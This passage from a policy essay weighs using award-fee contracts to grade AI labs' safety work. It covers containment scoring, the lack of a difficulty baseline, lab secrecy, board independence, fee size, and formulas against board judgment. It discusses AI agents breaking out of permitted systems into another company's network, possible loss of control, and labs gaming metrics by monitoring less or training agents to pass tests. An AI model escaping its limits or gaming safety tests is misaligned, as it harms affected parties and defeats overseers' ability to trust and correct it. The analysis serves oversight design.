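**The worst outcomes are rare or come late.** The sample board can score containment because break-ins have become common enough to observe. The outcomes that worry people most have never happened, so a careless lab and a careful one would both have clean records. Recovering fees after such an event would not help. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that losing control of AI more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, makes the same objection to liability insurance and compensation funds, which assume that someone can pay for the harm afterward.

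Smaller incidents can stand in for disasters as a measure of safety only if the labs that prevent them are also better at preventing disasters. Break-ins by AI agents are probably a better guide than Hanford's injury counts, because an agent that ignores the limits of a test is doing on a small scale what people fear a more capable one might do, though nobody has the data to confirm this.

**There is no agreed baseline.** Weapons programs started with an official estimate of cost and schedule, but nobody has a comparable estimate for making advanced AI safe. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". A mediocre lab could earn a 95 if the problem is very easy, while an excellent lab would fail if it is impossible. A board that did not know how hard the problem was could not tell how much of the result to credit to the lab.

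Labs have not agreed on how often to test their models. When Hastings-Woodhouse compared their safety policies in 2025, OpenAI's policy called for tests each time effective computing power doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Effective computing power includes improvements in algorithms. For a 64-fold increase, those rules would require six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at DeepMind. An award-fee board could choose its own standard, but the lab could reasonably dispute it.

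Agents also become more capable over the life of a contract. A containment score of 80 for a weak agent in the first year means something different from an 80 for a much stronger agent in the fifth, so a steady or rising score would not necessarily show that the lab's safety work had kept up.

**The lab knows more than the board.** Program offices had this problem too, but it is worse with a lab because its staff may be the only people who have seen the records of what a model did. In the sample case, the other company noticed the break-in. If the agents had instead entered one of the lab's internal systems, the board might have learned of it only if the lab reported it.

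The lab's employees could fill some of the gap. The usual award-fee process lets a contractor's managers present their own assessment to the board but has no similar step for an engineer who disagrees with them. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for dissent that would have to resolve each concern, not merely record it. Someone else could present the concern so that the employee stayed anonymous. The sample plan could require the board to hear such concerns before it scores each period, which might have helped Walter Tamosaitis at Hanford.

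**Few experts are independent.** A board needs people who understand the most advanced models, and most such people work for the labs, used to work for them, or depend on them for access. Four of the eleven participants in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* said government laboratories were far behind the industry, especially in talent. A rule that excluded everyone with a past connection to a lab might leave a board that the lab could easily mislead. The department would probably have to accept former lab employees who had sold their shares and had no plans to return.

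The board would not solve the problem by adopting the industry's standards, because the contractors would have helped to write the scale that determined their own profit. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are creating a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, although they had not agreed on key issues when Inc. Russia reported on it.

**The fee may be small beside the lab's other income.** According to a Common Dreams article, Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade and is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. Spread evenly, the commitment is about $142 million a day. The entire fee in the sample contract, $20 million over five years, would cover less than three and a half hours of it. About 80 percent of the commitment is reportedly non-cancellable, and the article argues that this gives Anthropic a powerful incentive against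 any pause. Losing $1.1 million seems very unlikely to make a company of that size delay a product.

The fee might still matter to the managers who run the contract if the lab tied their bonuses to the score, as many defense contractors did. A published low score could also worry customers and investors more than the lost money would. But neither effect depends much on the size of the fee, so grading a lab's safety work might do almost as much good without a payment.

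An award fee would matter more to a lab if a public project paid for all frontier development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that if past trends continue, a single frontier training run will cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade. Under a $100 billion contract with the sample plan's terms, the award-fee pool would be $7 billion, and the bad half-year would cost the lab about $550 million. The lab would also have fewer other sources of income if governments banned frontier training outside the project, as Forethought proposes.

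But the government would then depend heavily on the lab and could not easily replace it without delaying a project it considered vital to national security. Officials might therefore be most reluctant to withhold the fee when it was large enough to matter. The Energy Department did give Bechtel low scores at Hanford, but the department was not racing a foreign rival to finish the plant.

### Would a formula work better?

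A formula does not require a panel to understand the lab or resist its managers. The best argument against one is that a lab could game most formulas more easily than it could mislead a competent board. If the contract deducted $200,000 for every break-in that the lab's monitoring recorded, the lab could keep its whole fee by monitoring less. If the contract paid for each safety test passed, the lab could train its agents to pass those tests.

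AI safety work meets the federal test for an award fee because officials cannot set workable targets for it in advance. A board can ask whether a lab has a clean record because its safeguards worked or because it did not look for problems, and it can penalize conduct that nobody thought to prohibit in the contract. The government accepts the extra cost of running an award fee to get this judgment. The audits show that boards have often used it badly, so an award fee for safety work would need a strict board, and the board's scores should not be trusted automatically.

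A formula could still set part of the fee, as on the Joint Strike Fighter, if the lab did not control the measurement. For containment in the sample plan, outside testers could try ten times each period to lure the agents out of their permitted systems, and the lab would earn $42,000 for each failed attempt.

In the bad half-year, the agents might have resisted nine of the ten attempts and then broken into the other company during an unrelated security test. Under the formula alone, the lab would have received $378,000 for containment. A board could have reduced that to zero if its members were willing.
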